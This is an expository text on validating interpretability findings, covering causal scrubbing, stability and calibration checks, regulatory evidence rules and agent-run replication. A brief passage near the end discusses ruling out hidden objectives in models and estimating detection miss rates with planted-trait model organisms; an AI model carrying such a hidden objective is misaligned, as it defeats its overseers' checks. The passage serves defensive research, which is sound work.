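Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from a nonprofit AI safety group, tests an explanation by working out which differences between prompts it implies don't matter. For example, if a head only registers whether a name is repeated, its output on one sentence with a repeated name should be interchangeable with its output on any other. In most activation patching, researchers swap in an activation that could change the answer. In causal scrubbing, they swap in activations that should preserve the behaviour if the explanation is right:

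1. Write the explanation as a small diagram of variables, such as "which name is repeated", and match each variable to a part of the model.
2. For each prompt and each part, pick another prompt at random on which the variable has the same value, and copy in the activation from that prompt.
3. For parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, copy in activations from any prompt at all.
4. Run the model with all the replacements and measure how much worse it does.

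The usual score is the share of the model's performance that survives:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L$ is the average prediction error, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the error when the model's outputs are shuffled between prompts. If the model's loss is 1, the shuffled loss is 5 and the scrubbed loss is 2, the explanation recovers 75% of the gap between the shuffled loss and the model's loss.

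Scrubbing tests an explanation's claims about what each component does, as well as its choice of components. Suppose someone claims that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on only the name to avoid. Scrubbing could replace their output on "Mary and John … John" with their output on "John and Mary … John", because John is repeated in both. But these heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name, so the replacement would steer the Name Movers to the wrong name and lower the score. Measuring faithfulness wouldn't reveal this error, because the circuit contains the right heads.

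Redwood Research used the method to refine explanations of how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another model checks whether parentheses are balanced. Lan and colleagues describe a forum comment in which a researcher applied it to the IOI circuit. Only fractions of the original logit differences remained, a worse result than expected from the circuit's faithfulness score, though the researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers.

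A high score can also mislead. The explanation "the output depends on the whole input, through the whole model" allows no informative swaps, so it scores 100% without explaining anything. Errors on different prompts can cancel out. If scrubbing lowers the loss from 1 to 0.5 on half the prompts and raises it to 1.5 on the rest, the average is still 1 and the score is 100%, although the explanation fails on every prompt. Comparing the losses prompt by prompt would reveal this. A commentary called *interpretability science* raises the problem of cancellation and adds that a single number is hard to interpret without a reference value. For example, a score of 75% is unimpressive if random explanations of the same size score 70%.

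### Stating assumptions and reporting stability

Lin and Liu want authors to disclose what their causal claims depend on. They propose five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is about a cause or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that justifies the step from the experiment to the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
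4. For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions were false.

Lin and Liu would want the paper on the IOI circuit to list the assumptions behind activation patching and test two of them: that the circuit contains every route to the answer, and that patching does not activate a route that is normally dormant.

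Disclosing an assumption doesn't detect an error, but it can show which experiment is missing. Someone who has written that patching a direction doesn't activate a dormant pathway has a reason to patch the whole component for comparison. Makelov and colleagues used this comparison to expose the illusory direction in the layer 8 MLP. For most assumptions, authors can meet the fourth requirement without an experiment, by writing a sentence about what would refute the assumption. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become boilerplate and ask reviewers to distinguish real tests from routine wording.

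Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the circuit search on at least 100 resampled datasets, then reporting how much the circuits overlap and how much their error varies. They also recommend varying the strength of the intervention. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most when the added noise had an amplitude of about 0.2, so there is reason to doubt a circuit found only near that value.

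Their tentative threshold, an average Jaccard index above 0.8, should account for circuit size. Two random circuits that each contain 90% of a model's connections will share about 81% of all connections and together cover 99%, giving an index of 0.82. They would pass, whereas two circuits of 10 connections that share eight would score 0.67 and fail. A fairer test would compare the overlap with that of random circuits of the same size. Even then, stability would not show that a circuit is correct, because the search may make the same mistake each time.

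### Checking the instrument first

Reblitz-Richardson recommends four steps before trusting a measurement: calibrate it on cases with known answers, check it against a second outcome, calculate whether the experiment can detect the effect, and report the layer relative to where the model commits to its answer. Problems with calibration and depth account for several of the errors in that research program. The other two steps are less familiar to interpretability researchers.

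Measuring a second outcome can help show whether erratic results come from a faulty patch. In Llama-3.1, swapping content between matched requests sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the model's tendency to refuse. The same patch moved the model's moral judgment of the requests in a consistent direction, so the patch was working. The refusal score had little room to change because the model already refused these requests 83% to 100% of the time.

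Reblitz-Richardson wanted to estimate a ratio whose confidence interval ran from −2.3 to 4.9. A power calculation showed that no feasible number of prompts would narrow the interval enough, because the refusal score was stuck near its maximum. The calculation took an afternoon with saved results and avoided a wasted run.

These checks can overturn a finding. Pushing Llama's activations along a "harmfulness" direction had seemed to flip 23% of its replies between compliance and refusal. In a later control on 100 items, the direction flipped none, while some random directions of the same length flipped most of the borderline replies. The 23% flip rate was therefore not evidence that the model uses that direction.

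### A rule for official documents

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when a circuit is good enough evidence for the documents that the EU's AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems. The provider lists every reasonable combination of settings, with a citation for each option, and publishes the program that turns a circuit into a claim. The provider then computes

$$\pi^* = \frac{\text{number of combinations that give the most common claim}}{\text{number of combinations that give any claim}}$$

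The claim is fit to file if $\pi^*$ is at least $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. Mahale considers tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. In the IOI study $\pi^*$ was only 41%, and even a version of the claim with just two possible values reached only 73%.

The rule is attractive because a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. But the provider chooses the list, so it can influence the result. Suppose two metrics point to early layers and two to late layers, so $\pi^*$ is 50%. Adding six minor variants of the first two raises $\pi^*$ to 80%, enough to pass at the loosest tolerance. Vague claims also pass easily, since every analyst would agree that "the behaviour involves attention heads".

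Combinations that find no circuit don't count against the claim either. In Mahale's study they were just over half of all combinations, and including them would lower $\pi^*$ from 41% to about 20%. Mahale requires providers to report how many combinations they discarded, but a regulator should also limit how many they can discard.

### Review that continues after publication

Some errors become visible only when someone compares two studies. Lan and colleagues cite two peer-reviewed papers in which Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) gave contradictory explanations of how small networks learn group operations, a generalization of arithmetic. Wu and colleagues (2025) concluded that each explanation was partly right and that the two papers' methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

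Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and objections to individual plots, and revise them at any time. The forum comment about the IOI circuit is the kind of result they want to preserve. The platform would also record which claims depend on which others. If someone found that a head in the IOI circuit had the wrong label, the platform could alert everyone whose benchmark treats that label as correct. Useful checks would gradually become guidelines, which Lan and colleagues regard as minimum requirements rather than proof of quality.

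The case of the two explanations only modestly supports the platform, because ordinary publication did resolve the disagreement, though it took a third paper. The platform also needs volunteers, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that checking other people's work brings little prestige. They suggest public portfolios of reviews and credit for partial contributions, but no one has tested whether these would attract enough people.

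### Testing a claim about an attention head

Ordinary patching can't establish that head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the three Name Movers, moves the right name to the last position of an IOI prompt. If restoring the head in a corrupted run brings back the answer "Mary", the head may have copied "Mary", or it may only have passed later layers a signal to output the name that appears first, while the name itself arrived by another route. The recovery would be the same in both cases.

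Giving the head a name that isn't in the prompt can test whether it copies names or only signals "choose the first name". Researchers could run the model on "When Anna and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and save the information that the head would bring over from Anna's position. They could then run the original prompt, which has Mary in place of Anna, and insert the saved information into this head alone, keeping its attention weights fixed. If the head copies names, the logit for "Anna" should rise. If it only signals "choose the first name", the logit for "Anna" should not rise, because Mary and Anna occupy the same position.

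Before looking at the results, researchers should fix the templates, the corruption and the replacement activations, and decide what would refute the claim. For example, they could require "Anna" to gain at least 0.2 logits more than the average of 50 names that appear in neither prompt, to rule out a general push toward names. They should measure the gain in both the head's direct contribution to the logits and the final output, because the Negative Name Movers in later layers may suppress a name that the head has copied.

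The number of templates depends on how much the effect varies. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$ at the usual 5% threshold, a standard approximation is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across templates. If a pilot study gives $\sigma = 0.5$ logits, detecting 0.2 logits takes about 49 templates. A thousand sentences from three templates wouldn't be a substitute, because sentences that share a template tend to share its quirks. For the same reason, resampling should draw whole templates rather than single sentences.

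The test also needs controls. As a positive control, the inserted name should gain when the test is run on the name-moving head of a network trained to contain an IOI circuit. As a negative control, it should gain no more than the other 50 names in a GPT-2 with random weights. Inserting the information for "Mary" from another sentence that has Mary in the same position should change little. If it changes a lot, the head is moving something besides the name.

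So far the test covers what the head can do. To find out whether the model depends on it, the researchers can replace the head's output with its value from a prompt with unrelated names. Since backup heads may take over, they should also do this to groups of Name Movers and their backups together. The combined results then have a fairly clear interpretation:

| Inserted name gains | Replacing the head hurts performance | Interpretation |
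| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The head copies names, and the model relies on it |
| Yes | Only when other heads are replaced too | The head copies names, but others can do its job |
| No | Yes | The head matters for some other reason |
| No | No | The claim fails, if the positive control worked |

Anyone who used attribution patching to choose the head should check the whole ranking with exact patches, not just the top. Patching all 144 heads in both directions on 100 prompts takes 28,800 runs. That is about 15 seconds of computing at the same optimistic rate that gave the half-hour estimate for a sweep of every connection. The same check on the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take about two hours.

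Final results should come from names and templates that were not used to choose the head or the settings. The researchers can then repeat the test with average activations as the replacement and with a second way of corrupting the prompt, and report every result.

In other model families, the claim to test is that some head, in any position, copies the name. Picking the best of 1,024 heads can produce a false positive, because about 51 would pass a 5% threshold by chance even if none copied names. Each model therefore needs one set of prompts for finding the head and another for testing it. If the test succeeds in GPT-2 and Pythia but fails in Llama and Gemma, the paper should claim the mechanism only for GPT-2 and Pythia.

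### Testing a reading from the logit lens

Suppose a model answers "red" when someone asks for the color of the fourth planet from the sun, and the logit lens shows "Mars" at a middle layer. The claim is that the model first works out "Mars" and then uses it to find the color. But words like "planet" and "sun" may raise the score for "Mars" whether or not the model uses it.

The researchers should first fix the layer, the token position and the rank that counts as a success. With 32 layers and 20 tokens there are 640 places to look, and a suitable word may well appear in one of them by chance. "Mars" should rank above other planets on these prompts, but not on matched prompts about the third planet. A prompt that asks for the planet's name can serve as a positive control at layers just before the answer. If the lens doesn't show "Mars" even there, the word's absence on the color question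 is uninformative. Repeating the test with a tuned lens or a J-lens would show whether the result depends on the choice of lens.

The decisive step is to intervene by replacing the "Mars" direction with the "Earth" direction at that layer and checking whether the answer changes from "red" to "blue". The answer could change merely because the "Earth" direction happens to promote the word "blue". A better test makes the same replacement on a second question, such as how many moons the planet has. If the model represents the planet and uses that representation for both questions, the second answer should change from two to one, which wouldn't happen if the direction only promoted "blue".

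The result also depends on the layer at which "Mars" is replaced. If patching shows that the model has determined the answer "red" by layer 18, replacing "Mars" at layer 22 will probably have no effect, even if the model used "Mars" earlier. And if the lens doesn't find "Mars" at any layer, the model may still have used it.

### How much testing each use needs

Running all these checks on every idea would be wasteful. The amount of testing should depend on what someone will do with the result.

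| Use | Suitable standard |
| --- | --- |
| Forming a hypothesis | Any fast method on a few prompts, with a note of how many prompts, layers and components the researcher tried |
| Publishing a mechanism | Settings fixed in advance, controls, new prompts, resampling, exact patches, and a prediction that separates the claim from a rival |
| Supporting a safety or regulatory claim | All of the above on the model in use, plus repetition by another team, agreement across reasonable settings, and a known rate of misses |

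A method's miss rate matters because safety claims are often about absence, for example that a model has no hidden objective. One convincing case can show that a mechanism exists, but ruling one out requires a method that would have found it. Testing the method on model organisms with a planted trait can give a rough estimate of the miss rate, but it takes many models. If a method finds the trait in all of 30 independent models, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The models should also vary in how they acquired the trait, since lens scores for the same trait differed by a factor of 20 between training methods.

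A regulator also needs evidence about the version of the model that the public uses. A circuit found in an earlier checkpoint or a smaller model in the same family can suggest where to look, but further training may have changed the mechanism.

### Whether AI agents make replication cheaper

Much of the work in these tests is routine, so AI agents might do it. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that proposes explanations of AI models, runs the experiments and checks the results. The system has a library of 32 interpretability methods, including activation patching and vocabulary projection (the family that contains the logit lens). One agent tests whether a supported conclusion still holds when the method, dataset or model changes.

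The evaluation covered 16 recent papers on nine topics. The system received only the claim from each paper and could not consult the paper or its code, so it had to design its own test. Three human experts and two AI models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored each attempt on its design, execution, analysis and use of data. They also scored attempts by Claude Code, a general programming agent, and AI Scientist, an earlier automated research system.

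The human experts gave *Mechanist* between 83% and 92% on the four criteria, roughly 9 to 13 percentage points more than Claude Code and 31 to 38 more than AI Scientist. *Mechanist*'s lowest score was for design. On papers about safety, it averaged 67%, compared with 48% for Claude Code. AI Scientist often used up its budget on missing software and unusual file layouts. Claude Code handled those problems better but sometimes replaced the method an experiment required with a different one.

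These scores measure how well the agents carried out the experiments, not how many of the 16 claims held up. A careful replication that contradicts a paper can score well, but the criteria still lean toward agreement. An attempt earns credit if its conclusion matches the original or if it gives a plausible reason for the difference, so an agent that correctly found a paper to be wrong would have to explain the difference, while one that repeated the paper's mistake would not.

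The scores also don't show that replication now takes less work overall. Agents probably reduce the time people spend writing code, but someone still has to check the results. Three experts each assessed 48 attempts, making 144 assessments in all. The AI judges also ranked *Mechanist* first, but their scores differed less between systems. Wang, Fang and colleagues attribute this to the experts' sensitivity to subtle errors. If they are right, AI judges can't yet replace the experts.

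Agents also produce new explanations that need testing. *Mechanist* reports that Pythia-1B has separate heads for stating facts and for reporting other people's beliefs. In one example, James wrongly believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and the model is asked either where the final is or where James thinks it is. Zeroing three "personal belief" heads lowered accuracy on the factual question from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on the question about James to 1.00. Removing random heads changed little.

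A simpler explanation also fits these figures: the three heads may favor remembered facts over whatever the prompt states, without representing anyone's beliefs. Removing them would then make the model repeat "Los Angeles" in both cases, which is wrong for the first question and right for the second. One could test this by putting the false location in the prompt without attributing it to anyone, for example as a misprint on a poster. If zeroing the heads makes the model repeat the misprint just as often, there is no need to call them belief heads.
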